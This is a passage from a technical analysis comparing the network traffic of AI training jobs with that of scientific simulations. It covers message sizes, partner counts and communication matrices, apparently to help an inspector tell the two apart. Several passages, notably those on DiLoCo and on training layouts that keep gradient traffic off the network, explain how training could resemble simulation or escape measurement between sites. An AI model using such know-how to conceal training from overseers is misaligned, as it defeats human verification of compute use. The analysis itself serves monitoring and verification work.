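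Three symmetric pairs are easy to tell from the single one-way band of a ring all-reduce, but many simulations do not produce them.

Irregular meshes break up the bands. Programs that model a coastline or the inside of a fusion reactor use cells of varying shapes and sizes, and partitioning software cuts the mesh into pieces of similar workload. The pieces have different numbers of neighbors, and adjacent pieces may not have nearby rank numbers. Sreepathi, D'Azevedo and colleagues (2016), in *Communication Characterization and Optimization of Applications Using Topology-Aware Task Mapping*, describe the communication patterns of climate codes and of XGC, a fusion code, as unstructured and hard to predict. XGC's users can also choose between two ways of numbering the ranks.

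Adaptive refinement uses smaller cells where the solution changes quickly. If cells on one side of a boundary are half as wide as on the other, four fine blocks can border one face of a coarse block, so the number of exchange partners and the message sizes vary. *BATSRUS GPU* (2025), which describes a code that simulates the Earth's magnetic surroundings, distinguishes transfers to neighbors with smaller, larger and equal-sized cells. *AMReX* (2020) describes a library for such grids that must search for overlapping blocks to determine which blocks exchange data. The library stores the resulting list for reuse, but the list changes whenever the program refines a different part of the grid.

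Particles cause a similar problem when they crowd into some regions and leave others nearly empty. *Load balancing for adaptive-precision interatomic potentials in materials science* (2026) compares ways for LAMMPS to even out the work. The program can shift the planes that separate the regions, which changes the sizes of messages but not which ranks exchange them. It can also cut the whole space in two, then each part in two, and so on, which fits the particles better but gives regions irregular sets of neighbors. On 8 × 8 × 4 ranks, the first method has 17 boundaries that can move independently, and the second has 255.

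The communication software can make a halo exchange hard to recognize in network traffic, even on a simple grid. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) describes an ocean model written in JAX, a framework common in machine learning, with four ways to exchange halos. One uses an all-gather to copy the whole field to every device. Another uses an all-to-all with blocks of equal size, so devices that hold none of the needed values still send full-sized messages of zeros. A third exchanges halos in rounds, and each device has one partner per round. *IB-Flows* (2026) reports that a program for simulating flow around moving structures uses NCCL collectives for one of its halo exchanges. In the new GROMACS version, GPUs exchange halos without MPI by writing directly into each other's memory.

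### Small all-reduces

Most simulations also perform all-reduces, usually on one or a few numbers, and often to choose the length of the time step. If the step is too long for the cell size, errors grow until the results are useless. Each rank finds the longest safe step for its own cells, and an all-reduce that takes the minimum instead of the sum gives every rank the shortest of these. LULESH does this in every step.

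The all-reduce that determines the time step has a payload of a single number, but it can still be slow. *Massively parallel numerical simulations with Julia* (2026) reports that in tests on a German supercomputer, with enough ranks, determining the time step took as long as the main calculation. Simulations with a fixed time step can skip this all-reduce.

Iterative solvers need all-reduces too. Many simulations solve a system of equations with at least one unknown per cell, often using the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess over many iterations. Each iteration multiplies a matrix by a vector, which requires a halo exchange, and computes at least two dot products. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Each rank adds up its own part, and an all-reduce sums the partial totals, to which each rank contributes 8 bytes regardless of the grid's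 size.

With blocks of 512 cells per side on 64 ranks, each rank would send 12.6 megabytes per iteration in the halo exchange for one variable, and 96 bytes in the two all-reduces if they used recursive doubling. A solver that needs 100 iterations would perform 200 all-reduces per time step, about as many as the 202 collectives per step in the Llama 8B trace. An observer could therefore distinguish the two jobs by the size of their collectives, but not by the number. A default PyTorch gradient bucket is about three million times as large as a dot product's payload.

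In *Union*, Wang, Mubarak and colleagues (2024) modeled AI training and scientific simulation jobs to study how they interfere with each other on a shared network. Their version of Nekbone, a fluid-dynamics test program built around the conjugate gradient method, performs many 8-byte collectives and sends its neighbors messages of up to 165 kibibytes. MILC, a particle-physics code, sends its neighbors 486 kibibytes at a time. They modeled CosmoFlow, a neural network for cosmology, as performing a 28.15-mebibyte all-reduce every 129 milliseconds.

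They also recorded AlexNet, an image-recognition network, being trained on 512 servers. Its gradients totaled 235 mebibytes per update, but before each update the ranks exchanged many messages of 4 and 25 bytes to coordinate it. The median message size could make this job look like a simulation, so the share of bytes sent in large collectives is a safer measure.

### Eight codes on 256 processors

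The classic measurements of these patterns come from *Communication Requirements and Interconnect Optimization for High-End Scientific Applications*, in which Kamil, Oliker and colleagues studied how much network capacity supercomputers need. They logged the size and destination of MPI calls in eight scientific codes, leaving out the startup phase. For the comparison on 256 processors, they counted two processors as partners only if they exchanged messages of at least 2 kilobytes, roughly the amount of data that had to be in transit to keep one of the best links of the time busy.

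About 90 percent of the collective messages were 2 kilobytes or smaller, and almost half were under 100 bytes. Point-to-point messages were much larger, and in six of the eight codes more than three quarters of them exceeded 2 kilobytes. The partner counts varied widely:

| Code | Subject | Most partners | Average partners | Point-to-point share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | Einstein's equations on a grid | 6 | 5 | 98.0% |
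| LBCFD | Fluid flow on a lattice | 6 | 6 | 99.8% |
| GTC | Fusion plasma, with particles and a grid | 10 | 4 | 40.8% |
| SuperLU | Sparse systems of equations | 30 | 30 | 81.0% |
| MADbench | Cosmic background radiation | 44 | 39 | 66.5% |
| BBeam3D | Colliding particle beams | 66 | 66 | 99.2% |
| PMEMD | Molecular dynamics | 255 | 55 | 97.7% |
| PARATEC | Electrons in materials | 255 | 255 | 99.8% |

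Cactus is a classic example of halo exchange. Its communication matrix has diagonal bands, and each processor has at most six partners. The average is below six because blocks at the outer boundary have fewer neighbors. An 8 × 8 × 4 arrangement without wraparound would average exactly five. LBCFD moves data in 27 directions, but its programmers reduced the number of partners to six. GTC cuts a ring-shaped plasma into slices, so each processor exchanges particles with the slices on either side and also communicates with processors that share its slice.

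The other five codes have 30 or more partners on average, because they rely on Fourier transforms, matrix algebra or long-range forces. In PMEMD, the traffic between two processors decreases with the distance between their regions, which explains the gap between its maximum and its average. A rule based on every simulation having only a handful of partners would have failed for most of this sample.

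Message sizes separate the two kinds of communication more reliably. *Understanding Ultra-Scale Application Communication Requirements*, an earlier version of the study by Kamil, Shalf and colleagues, gives the medians. In Cactus, the median point-to-point message was 300 kilobytes and the median collective message was 8 bytes. GTC made more collective calls than point-to-point calls, but its median collective message was 100 bytes and its median point-to-point message was 128 kilobytes. MADbench, a dense-matrix code, was the exception, with a median collective message of 163 kilobytes. In an atmosphere model from the same paper, each process had two partners when the model was divided along one dimension and an average of 15 when it was divided along two.

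The number of partners also depends on the threshold. With a 26-neighbor stencil, the 512-cell block would have 18 partners above a 2-kilobyte threshold, because the corner messages fall below it. For a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second with a delay of two microseconds, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 100 kilobytes, and only the six face neighbors would count as partners.

### Measurements on GPU machines

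*Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns* (Nansamba, Namugwanya and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of test programs on Tioga, which has AMD MI250X GPUs, and Dane, which has only CPUs. In Kripke, a program that simulates particles passing through matter, ranks at the corners of the domain had three communication partners and those in the middle had six. In the largest GPU run, with 64 processes, messages averaged 87 kilobytes and the largest was 34 megabytes.

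Kripke's message totals fit the neighbor pattern exactly. In all eight runs, on both machines and with 8 to 512 processes, the total is what it would be if every pair of blocks that share a face exchanged 640 messages in each direction. For example, a 4 × 4 × 4 grid of processes has 144 such pairs, and 144 × 2 × 640 gives the 184,320 messages in the published table.

AMG2023 solves systems of equations on a series of increasingly coarse grids. On the fine grids, its processes exchange data with nearby processes. On the coarse grids, each process holds so little of the grid that the neighboring data it needs is spread across many other processes. In the 512-process run on Dane, some processes had more than 100 partners. The fine grids accounted for most of the bytes, so weighting partners by volume makes the local pattern visible again. AMG2023's messages averaged 1,271 bytes in the largest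 GPU run, less than the 2-kilobyte threshold, so small point-to-point messages do not rule out a halo exchange.

### More ranks, smaller halos

Spreading a fixed problem over more ranks makes each block smaller. With P ranks in a three-dimensional decomposition, the halo per rank shrinks in proportion to P to the power of 2/3. The table shows this for a grid with 2,048 cells per side and five 8-byte variables, next to a ring all-reduce of 16 gigabytes of gradients:

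| Ranks | Cells per block side | Halo sent per rank and step | All-reduce sent per rank and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 62.9 MB | 31.5 GB |
| 512 | 256 | 15.7 MB | 31.94 GB |
| 4,096 | 128 | 3.9 MB | 31.99 GB |

Total halo traffic still grows, because the cuts create more surface. Nansamba and colleagues ran the same problem in Laghos, a gas-dynamics program, on 112 processes and then on eight times as many, and their measurements roughly follow this rule. The rule predicts that traffic per process will fall to a quarter and that the total will double. Traffic per process for the whole run fell from 2.9 to 0.6 gigabytes, about a fifth of its earlier level, and the total rose by 66 percent. The average message shrank from 1,260 to 296 bytes.

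The shape of the regions also affects the traffic. If a program cuts the 2,048-cell grid into slabs along one axis, an inner rank sends two full cross-sections, or 336 megabytes, however thin its slab is. The size of its halo therefore stays constant as ranks are added, like the volume of an all-reduce, and the matrix shows the same two-neighbor chain as the metal rod. IB-Flows divides its fluid grid this way. So does the atom simulation in *SMC-AI* (2026), whose programmers preferred this layout partly because slabs need fewer messages.

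Many users also enlarge the problem as they use more servers. In the Aurora tests, the wind-farm simulation AMR-Wind had 256 × 256 × 256 cells on every rank at all scales up to 8,192 servers. The domain grew only horizontally, so an inner block had four face neighbors. The halo per rank also stays constant in such runs, so the difference in scaling appears only when a user runs the same problem on different numbers of ranks.

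## AI training that does not look like all-reduce

Plain data parallelism requires each GPU to hold the whole model. Developers divide larger models in other ways, and each way sends different data between different GPUs. Llama models with 70 billion parameters can serve as a common example. They have 80 layers and represent each token by 8,192 numbers between layers. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, with 2 bytes per number, the output of a layer (its activations) takes up

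1 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 134 MB.

Pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism all exchange arrays the size of a layer's activations, or pieces of them. These arrays grow with the amount of text and the width of the model, whereas a gradient array grows with the number of parameters.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different ranks. With four stages, each stage computes 20 of the 80 layers and sends the activations to the next stage. In the backward pass, each stage sends the gradients of the activations it received, an array of the same size, back to the previous stage. Training software cuts each batch into micro-batches and sends them through the pipeline one after another, so that all stages have work. If a micro-batch is one sequence, 134 megabytes cross each boundary between stages in the forward pass and another 134 in the backward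 pass. Avesani and colleagues point out that smaller micro-batches change the size and timing of the messages but not the total amount of data sent.

This produces the same pattern in the communication matrix as the metal rod. Message size may not distinguish the two jobs either, because a simulation that cuts the 2,048-cell grid into slabs sends 168 megabytes to each neighbor per time step.

Ranks that simulate a rod all exchange data at about the same moment, while messages in a pipeline start one after another along the chain, because stage 2 can't pass on a micro-batch before stage 1 has delivered it. Each training step begins with forward messages only and ends with backward messages only. In between, under a common schedule, each stage alternates between a forward pass for one micro-batch and a backward pass for another.

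The pipeline is also likely to communicate less often. If eight GPUs share each stage and each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, a stage needs about 0.27 seconds per micro-batch. An H100 can read and rewrite a 5.4-gigabyte slab in memory in about 3 milliseconds, so a simple simulation could exchange halos dozens of times in those 0.27 seconds. Simulations with more arithmetic per cell would exchange halos less often, closer to the pipeline's pace.

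Borzyk (2026), in *Understanding LLM Communication*, logged the NCCL operations of small language models over ten training steps on four GPUs. With one stage per GPU, the stages sent each other 3.75 gigabytes. This is exactly the volume expected from three boundaries between stages, 16 micro-batches per step and 4-mebibyte messages, if a gigabyte means 1,024 mebibytes. Borzyk then gave each GPU two separate groups of layers, which reduces idle time. This created seven boundaries and raised the volume to 8.75 gigabytes, which also matches the expected volume exactly. One of the seven boundaries connects the last GPU back to the first, so the GPUs form a ring with traffic in both directions, as in a simulation of a rod bent into a circle.

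In the run with one stage per GPU, the two end ranks each transferred more data than the middle ranks, 2.5 gigabytes against 1.5, although they have only one neighbor each. Borzyk suspected coordination work. Another possible cause is an exchange between the first and last stages, described by Li and colleagues. Both stages use the table that assigns numbers to each token, so they have to sum their gradients for it. If all the logged all-reduce traffic belonged to those two ranks, the end ranks would have transferred about 2.4 gigabytes each and the middle ranks about 1.6. The table is a large part of a small model, but this traffic was negligible in the models that Li and colleagues trained, which had up to 145 billion parameters.

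### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across a group of GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes a partial result, and an all-reduce adds up the partial results. The usual scheme needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each with the full 134-megabyte array as its payload. Li and colleagues count six per layer when the GPUs recompute activations instead of storing them, which saves memory.

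In a ring of eight GPUs, each GPU sends 235 megabytes per all-reduce. With four all-reduces in each of the 80 layers, each GPU sends 75 gigabytes per sequence. This would take 0.17 seconds over NVLink at 450 gigabytes per second, and 1.5 seconds over a network card at 50 gigabytes per second. The GPUs mostly have to wait for each transfer to finish, because the next operation needs the sum. Developers therefore usually keep a tensor-parallel group inside one server, so its traffic never reaches an outside switch.

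An observer with access to the NCCL logs would see the all-reduces clearly. On four GPUs with an eight-layer model, Borzyk recorded 23,980 all-reduces in ten steps, more than 20,000 of them with the expected payload of 4 mebibytes. Borzyk had predicted 1,280 and attributes the gap to finer synchronization within each layer. But the prediction counts each layer's all-reduces only once per step, and the GPUs repeat them for every micro-batch. If each step had 16 micro-batches, as in the pipeline runs, the usual four all-reduces per layer would give 20,480 log entries.

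A common variant called sequence parallelism replaces most of these all-reduces with all-gathers and reduce-scatters, so that each GPU stores only part of the activations between operations. When Borzyk turned it on, all-reduces fell to 2,900, alongside 32,724 all-gathers and 21,120 reduce-scatters, so counting only all-reduce calls would have missed most of the job's communication.

### Context parallelism

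For very long texts, even the activations of a single sequence can exceed a GPU's memory. Context parallelism gives each rank a section of the sequence. Most operations handle each token separately, so they need no communication. But attention relates each token to earlier ones, so it needs two arrays, called keys and values, from every section.

One solution is ring attention. Each rank computes with its own block of keys and values, passes the block to the next rank, and receives another from the rank before it. With N ranks, every rank has worked with every block after N − 1 rounds. Suppose 16 ranks share a sequence of 131,072 tokens, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers per token for keys and 1,024 for values, as in 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. A block is then 33.6 megabytes, and each rank sends 503 megabytes per layer in the forward pass.

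The matrix has the same one-way line as a ring all-reduce, but the exchange repeats in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Software can also collect all the blocks with an all-gather, which is the method NVIDIA's Megatron training software uses, according to Borzyk.

The traffic pattern can change during a training run. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta lengthened the sequences for its largest Llama 3 model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, and used context parallelism only for the long ones. A traffic signature recorded in the first weeks would therefore not have matched the traffic in the last weeks.

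### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models replace some layers with many parallel subnetworks called experts. A small gate network selects one or a few experts for each token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different ranks, so each rank sends its tokens to the ranks with the selected experts and then receives the results. Both transfers are all-to-alls, and the backward pass adds two more.

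If eight ranks each have 8,192 tokens and the gate sends each token to two experts, an even spread means that each rank sends 33.6 megabytes to each of the other seven, or 235 megabytes per all-to-all. Usually the spread is uneven and changes from batch to batch. Li and colleagues found that it became more even over the first 500 steps of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model, because training rewards the gate for balancing the load. The average volume grew over the same period because the gate, which could send a token to one or two experts, sent more of the tokens to two.

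They also found that, however uneven the load is, the all-to-all that returns results mirrors the one that sent the tokens out, and the backward pass repeats both. If rank 3 sends rank 5 twice its usual share, rank 5 later sends the same amount back. Over a full step, the matrix of this traffic is therefore uneven but symmetric. The matrix of an irregular halo exchange can also be uneven and symmetric, but each rank has far fewer partners. Simulations that rely on Fourier transforms resemble this traffic more closely, because they also fill the matrix with all-to-alls.

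The all-to-all exchange in a mixture-of-experts model may not appear in logs as an all-to-all, because software can distribute the tokens using other operations. Borzyk trained the same model with two methods of distributing tokens, and each run had 9,308 logged operations. Paired sends and receives made up 82.5 percent of them with the usual method, while all-gathers and reduce-scatters made up 97.2 percent with a method that copies all tokens to every GPU.

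### Parameter servers

Some training systems use parameter servers instead of a group of equal ranks. These separate machines store the model, and the training machines fetch the parameters they need and send back updates. This suits recommendation models, whose huge tables contain entries for individual users and products, because each batch uses only a few entries.

*Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One training job had 346 trainers and 124 parameter servers. If every trainer exchanges data with every server, the traffic matrix has two filled rectangles, one for each direction, which cover 39 percent of its off-diagonal entries. Trainers don't need to exchange data with each other, and neither do servers.

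Messages in a training workload averaged 20 kilobytes, and 99 percent were no larger than 50 kilobytes, so a detection rule based on long, heavy transfers would miss them. The traffic is still bursty, because many trainers contact one server at once and many servers respond to one trainer at once. ByteDance also uses parameter servers to produce recommendations for its users, but the machines producing them only fetch parameters. Updates sent back to the servers therefore distinguish training from this other use.

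### Networks split in space

Training some neural networks involves a true halo exchange. A convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, computes each output value from a small neighborhood of input values. It is a stencil whose coefficients change during training. When an image is split into regions across GPUs, the GPUs therefore exchange halos before every convolution and gradients for the halo values during the backward pass.

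Developers have reason to split individual examples across GPUs when the examples are very large, such as medical scans, weather fields or simulated volumes. A volume with 512 points per side and 16 numbers per point takes 4.3 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number, and training has to store a similar array for many layers. Halving the volume along each dimension gives eight GPUs one block each, and a convolution that reaches one point in each direction then needs a halo of 2.1 megabytes per face. Networks that work on irregular meshes, such as those trained to imitate fluid simulations, pass values along the mesh's edges. When the mesh is split across ranks, the ranks have irregular sets of neighbors, as in a simulation of a coastline.

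The sequence of message sizes can help tell such a job from a simulation. Many convolutional networks lower the resolution from layer to layer, so the halos usually shrink during the forward pass and grow during the backward pass. A simulation on a fixed grid repeats the same sizes. However, a solver that moves between fine and coarse grids, such as AMG2023, also sends messages that shrink and then grow.

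The size of the all-reduces is a better clue. The GPUs share the convolution coefficients, so each update still needs a gradient all-reduce. For a network with 10 million parameters, it carries 20 megabytes, far more than the few numbers that most simulations sum. Networks can also produce small all-reduces, for example when they normalize values by an average over all regions, so the presence of a large all-reduce is stronger evidence of training than the absence of small ones.

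### Training that rarely synchronizes

Data-parallel training that synchronizes at every step needs fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over internet connections would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, synchronizes much less often. It divides the processors into learners, each with its own copy of the model. A learner can be a single GPU or a whole cluster. Each learner trains separately for H steps, and then all of them compute

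Δ = average over learners of (parameters H steps ago − parameters now).

The learners treat Δ as a gradient and apply it to the shared parameters from H steps ago. They apply it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. All learners then continue from the new parameters.

At equal precision, Δ is as large as an ordinary gradient array, so each synchronization sends as much data as before, but the average traffic between learners falls by a factor of H. For example, if four learners in a ring train the 8-billion-parameter model, with its 16-gigabyte payload and two-second steps, each learner sends 24 gigabytes per synchronization. Each learner would average 12 gigabytes per second if it synchronized at every step. With H = 100, it averages 0.12 gigabytes per second, or about one gigabit per second.

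*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that the peak does not fall, because the 24 gigabytes still move at once. Streaming DiLoCo reduces the peak by dividing the model into fragments that the learners synchronize at different times. With 20 fragments, each learner in the example would send 1.2 gigabytes every ten seconds, so bursts would be 20 times as frequent but the average would stay the same.

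Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the all-reduce between learners. A central synchronizer collects fragments from the learners, combines them and sends back the result. It waits only for a minimum number of learners, so a slow or failed one does not stop the rest. The traffic matrix between learners looks like a parameter-server system's. Other variants average parameters between a few learners at a time or compress what they send. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) proposes scheduling synchronizations around other work on a shared cluster, so they would happen at irregular intervals.

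When a learner has many GPUs, they still exchange data at every step, so an inspector who measured traffic within one site would see ordinary training. The method conceals training best when the inspector can measure only the links between sites, or when each learner fits inside one NVLink domain.

The largest documented run in which every participant trained a full copy appears to be *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who could join and leave freely. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that the run synchronized at most 20 copies every 30 steps, and that the model was about seven times as large as the one in the previous largest decentralized run. 0G, a company that promotes a competing method, lists a compression factor of 146 for Covenant-72B. For 72 billion 4-byte values, this would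 reduce each participant's contribution from 288 gigabytes to about 2 and, combined with the 30-step interval, cut average traffic by a factor of more than 4,000.

0G's own method, DiLoCoX, dates from June 2025. Its developers say they demonstrated it on a model with 107 billion parameters, although 0G describes it as a training framework and not a released model. In *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos announces distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. It contrasts the project with runs like Covenant-72B, in which the smallest participant's memory limits the size of the model and each participant needs eight B200 GPUs at about $50 per hour. Pluralis reports training a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

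Large companies and public computing centers are also interested in DiLoCo. Google DeepMind (2026) used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Workshop slides by Ciccone (2025) describe a plan to train a 14-billion-parameter model on MareNostrum 5, a shared supercomputer in Barcelona, with a European grant of 250,000 H100-hours. The project was to start on a single cluster and continue with DiLoCo across several.

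### One job with three forms of parallelism

Large training runs combine these methods. A job with two-way tensor, two-way data and two-way pipeline parallelism needs eight ranks. Ranks 0 to 3 hold the first half of the layers, and ranks 4 to 7 the second half. Ranks 0, 1, 4 and 5 form one copy of the model, and the other four ranks form another. In the matrix, T stands for tensor, D for data and P for pipeline traffic:

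| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | | T | D | | P | | | |
| **1** | T | | | D | | P | | |
| **2** | D | | | T | | | P | |
| **3** | | D | T | | | | | P |
| **4** | P | | | | | T | D | |
| **5** | | P | | | T | | | D |
| **6** | | | P | | D | | | T |
| **7** | | | | P | | D | T | |

Each rank has three partners, at distances of 1, 2 and 4. A simulation that divides its region into eight blocks, arranged 2 × 2 × 2, and exchanges data across their faces fills the same entries of the traffic matrix.

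In the training job, however, the byte counts are very unequal. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 128 GPUs in 16 servers, with eight-way tensor, four-way data and four-way pipeline parallelism. Each copy of the model processes 16 micro-batches of one sequence per step. Each GPU holds 1/32 of the parameters, so its gradients total 4.4 gigabytes. The job uses a Megatron optimization that divides the pipeline messages among the eight GPUs of a server.

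| Form of parallelism | Who exchanges data | Sent per GPU and step | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | The eight GPUs of a server | 301 GB | NVLink |
| Data | Four GPUs with the same part of the model | 6.6 GB | Network |
| Pipeline | GPUs in adjacent stages | 0.27 GB (end stages) or 0.54 GB | Network |

Tensor parallelism accounts for about 98 percent of the bytes, but none of them cross the network. The gradient all-reduce accounts for more than 90 percent of the bytes that do. If the ranks are numbered by server, then by copy, then by stage, rank 0 sends gradients to rank 8, activations to rank 32, and nothing to the other 118 ranks outside its server. A step would take about six seconds, including the time stages spend waiting for micro-batches. A network monitor could record small pipeline messages throughout each step and a much larger transfer at the end.

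Li and colleagues found the same imbalance when training models with 39 to 145 billion parameters. Tensor parallelism produced more than 99 percent of the traffic in all their experiments. Most of the runs had only two copies of the model, but adding copies would at most double the gradient traffic per GPU. The amount of text per step matters more, because it increases tensor traffic but not gradient traffic. In Borzyk's small models, ten steps with tensor parallelism moved 88.6 gigabytes, compared with 6.4 gigabytes for data parallelism, although the tensor-parallel model had half as many layers.

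Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, calculated the shares for one of Huawei's own mixture-of-experts models, with two trillion parameters. They use "sequence parallelism" for methods that include ring attention. The last column leaves out tensor and sequence traffic, on the assumption that both stay within groups of closely connected processors:

| Form of parallelism | Share of all traffic | Share of the rest |
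|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 52.9% | – |
| Sequence | 44.08% | – |
| Expert | 1.54% | 51% |
| Data | 1.34% | 44% |
| Pipeline | 0.14% | 5% |

In an expert model like this, the all-to-alls can send more data over the network than gradient synchronization does. Gradient synchronization can also use groups of two sizes because, as Feng and colleagues explain, ranks with different experts still share attention layers. With eight-way expert parallelism, the group that sums attention gradients is eight times as large as the group that sums one expert's gradients.

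The combined traffic usually still includes a periodic gradient synchronization among ranks that hold the same part of the model. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism change which ranks synchronize and how much each sends, but model copies that train on different data must still combine their updates. DiLoCo makes this exchange less frequent, and parameter servers route it through other machines.

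The gradient all-reduce can also be missing from the network. Li and colleagues' 145-billion-parameter job had only one copy of the model, so it had no gradients to synchronize between copies. They also give an example with 32 GPUs in which each of four servers holds one pipeline stage, with two-way tensor and four-way data parallelism inside it, so all gradient traffic stays on NVLink. In racks that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, the same layout with one stage per rack could use eight-way tensor and nine-way data parallelism in every stage. The switches between the racks would carry little besides pipeline messages, which follow the pattern of a one-dimensional halo exchange.

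## Simulations that do not look like halo exchange

Halo exchange works because a stencil updates each cell using only that cell and those around it. Other scientific methods make every value depend on every other, so their ranks exchange data in large groups, much as in AI training. In some simulations, the ranks hardly communicate.

### Fourier transforms

A Fourier transform rewrites a field, such as the velocity of a fluid throughout a box, as a sum of waves. A program can then find the field's slope by multiplying each wave by a constant instead of comparing neighboring points. Spectral methods, which compute with these waves, are also more accurate than stencils for the same number of grid points. But each wave extends through the whole box, so its strength depends on every point in the grid.

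Programs compute the waves with the fast Fourier transform (FFT). In three dimensions, they transform every line of points along x, then y, then z. A rank can transform a line without communicating if it holds the whole line. If each rank holds a slab, a stack of complete x–y planes, it can do this for the x and y lines, but each z line runs through all the slabs. The ranks therefore perform a transpose, an all-to-all that gives each rank a slab cut in a different direction, with complete z lines.

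With N points per side and P ranks, each rank holds N³/P values and cuts them into P blocks, one for each rank. A complex number takes 16 bytes in double precision, so each rank sends each other rank

16 × N³/P² bytes.

For N = 4,096 and P = 1,024, each message is 1 mebibyte. A rank sends one to each of its 1,023 partners, so it sends nearly all of the gibibyte it holds. In the halo exchange of the 512-cell block, a rank sent about 1.2 percent of its data.

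Slabs can't use more ranks than there are planes. *P3DFFT* (Pekurovsky, 2019), a paper on a widely used FFT library, describes a way around this limit. The library arranges the ranks in rows and columns and gives each rank a pencil, a bundle of complete lines in one direction. It needs two transposes, one within each row and one within each column. With 1,024 ranks in a 32 × 32 arrangement, each pair in the same row or column exchanges 32 mebibytes in each direction. A rank sends almost twice as much in total as with slabs, but it has 62 partners instead of 1,023. If the ranks are numbered row by row, the communication matrix has filled squares along the diagonal, plus bands offset from the diagonal by multiples of 32.

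Simulations have used grids of this size for years. *Scaling of a Fast Fourier Transform and a Pseudo-spectral Fluid Solver* (2018) mentions a turbulence simulation with 4,096 points per side that used Pekurovsky's library to run on 32,768 cores, eight times as many as slabs would allow.

*GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes runs on the US supercomputer Frontier with grids of up to 32,768 points per side, or 35 trillion points in total. The largest used 4,096 servers with eight ranks each. In the fastest pencil layout, each message was only 128 kibibytes, but each rank had 32,767 partners and so sent 4 gibibytes per all-to-all. With 14 all-to-alls per time step, each rank sent about 60 gigabytes per step, nearly twice as much as it would send to sum the gradients of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each step took 13.1 seconds,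 including 8.5 seconds of communication. Simulations of this kind often need tens of thousands of steps, and 50,000 would take more than a week, so a steady rhythm that lasts for days is not specific to training.

Yeung and colleagues also tested layouts with two, four or eight ranks per row. They kept each row inside one server, so only the column exchanges crossed the network.

### Codes that rely on Fourier transforms

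Some climate models represent the atmosphere as waves on a sphere. *Toward GPU-Resident Climate Models* (2026) explains that these models use an FFT along longitude and a related transform along latitude, with row and column all-to-alls like those of the pencil layout. On larger numbers of servers, these exchanges take most of the run time.

Materials science is another major user. Plane-wave codes such as VASP, Qbox, Quantum ESPRESSO and PARATEC describe electrons as sums of waves and switch repeatedly between the waves and ordinary space. These codes are based on density functional theory. Kamil and colleagues cite an analysis of one US computing center where codes using this method made up more than three quarters of the materials science workload. In PARATEC, one transpose sent messages of about 32 kilobytes between all pairs of processors. Another involved only nearby ranks, which added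 traffic along the diagonal of the matrix.

Molecular dynamics programs often use FFTs to compute electrostatic forces, which reach too far to be ignored beyond a cutoff distance. In the particle mesh Ewald method, the program computes the forces between nearby charges directly, then spreads all charges onto a grid and uses FFTs to compute the rest. Such a job produces both halo exchanges and all-to-alls.

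An FFT can also be hard to recognize in a log. The program in *Scalable Multi-node Fast Fourier Transform on GPUs* (2022) performs its transposes with individual sends and receives instead of MPI's all-to-all call. Small transforms may not use the network at all. *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023), for example, describes a plan to run each Quantum ESPRESSO transform on two GPUs connected by NVLink.

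The closest match in AI training is expert parallelism, which also fills blocks of the communication matrix with all-to-alls. Message size doesn't reliably separate the two. In the earlier example of eight ranks that share a set of experts, each pair exchanged 33.6 megabytes (32 mebibytes), the same size as in the pencil example.

How even the message sizes are is more informative. The grid determines the size of every FFT block, so the blocks are equal or nearly equal and stay the same from step to step. In expert parallelism, message sizes usually vary from batch to batch, although this difference can fade as the load evens out during training. Gradient synchronization is a second clue. It normally follows the all-to-alls in training, whereas the turbulence code only needs the ranks to agree on the length of the time step.

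### LU factorization

The Linpack benchmark, which determines the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, solves a system of n equations with n unknowns. It uses LU factorization, which eliminates the unknowns one after another. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* describes the standard program.

The ranks form a grid of rows and columns. The program cuts the matrix into square blocks and deals them out in rotation, so that every rank holds blocks from all parts of the matrix. It then repeats four steps:

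1. The ranks in one column of the process grid factorize a panel, the leftmost strip of the remaining matrix. For each matrix column in the panel, they have to agree on the row with the largest entry, which takes a small collective.
2. Each of these ranks broadcasts its part of the panel along its row of the process grid.
3. The ranks in each column of the process grid swap matrix rows to match the choices made in step 1, and share the rows that end up on top.
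4. Every rank updates its part of the remaining matrix, which then loses one strip on the left and one at the top.

Suppose 256 ranks in a 16 × 16 grid factorize a matrix with 1,048,576 rows and columns, in blocks of 1,024. The matrix takes up 8.8 terabytes, or 34 gigabytes per rank. The first panel is 8.6 gigabytes, and each rank needs a sixteenth of it, or 537 megabytes. That amount falls to 268 megabytes halfway through the 1,024 iterations and to no more than 8 at the end. The swapped rows shrink in the same way. Netlib's *HPL_pdlaswp00N*, which documents a routine for step 3, gives a formula in which the transfer time is proportional to the number of columns still being updated.

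Training traffic shows no comparable steady fall toward zero, because a data-parallel job sends as much data in its last step as in its first. Longer text sequences can change the traffic during a run, but only in a few jumps.

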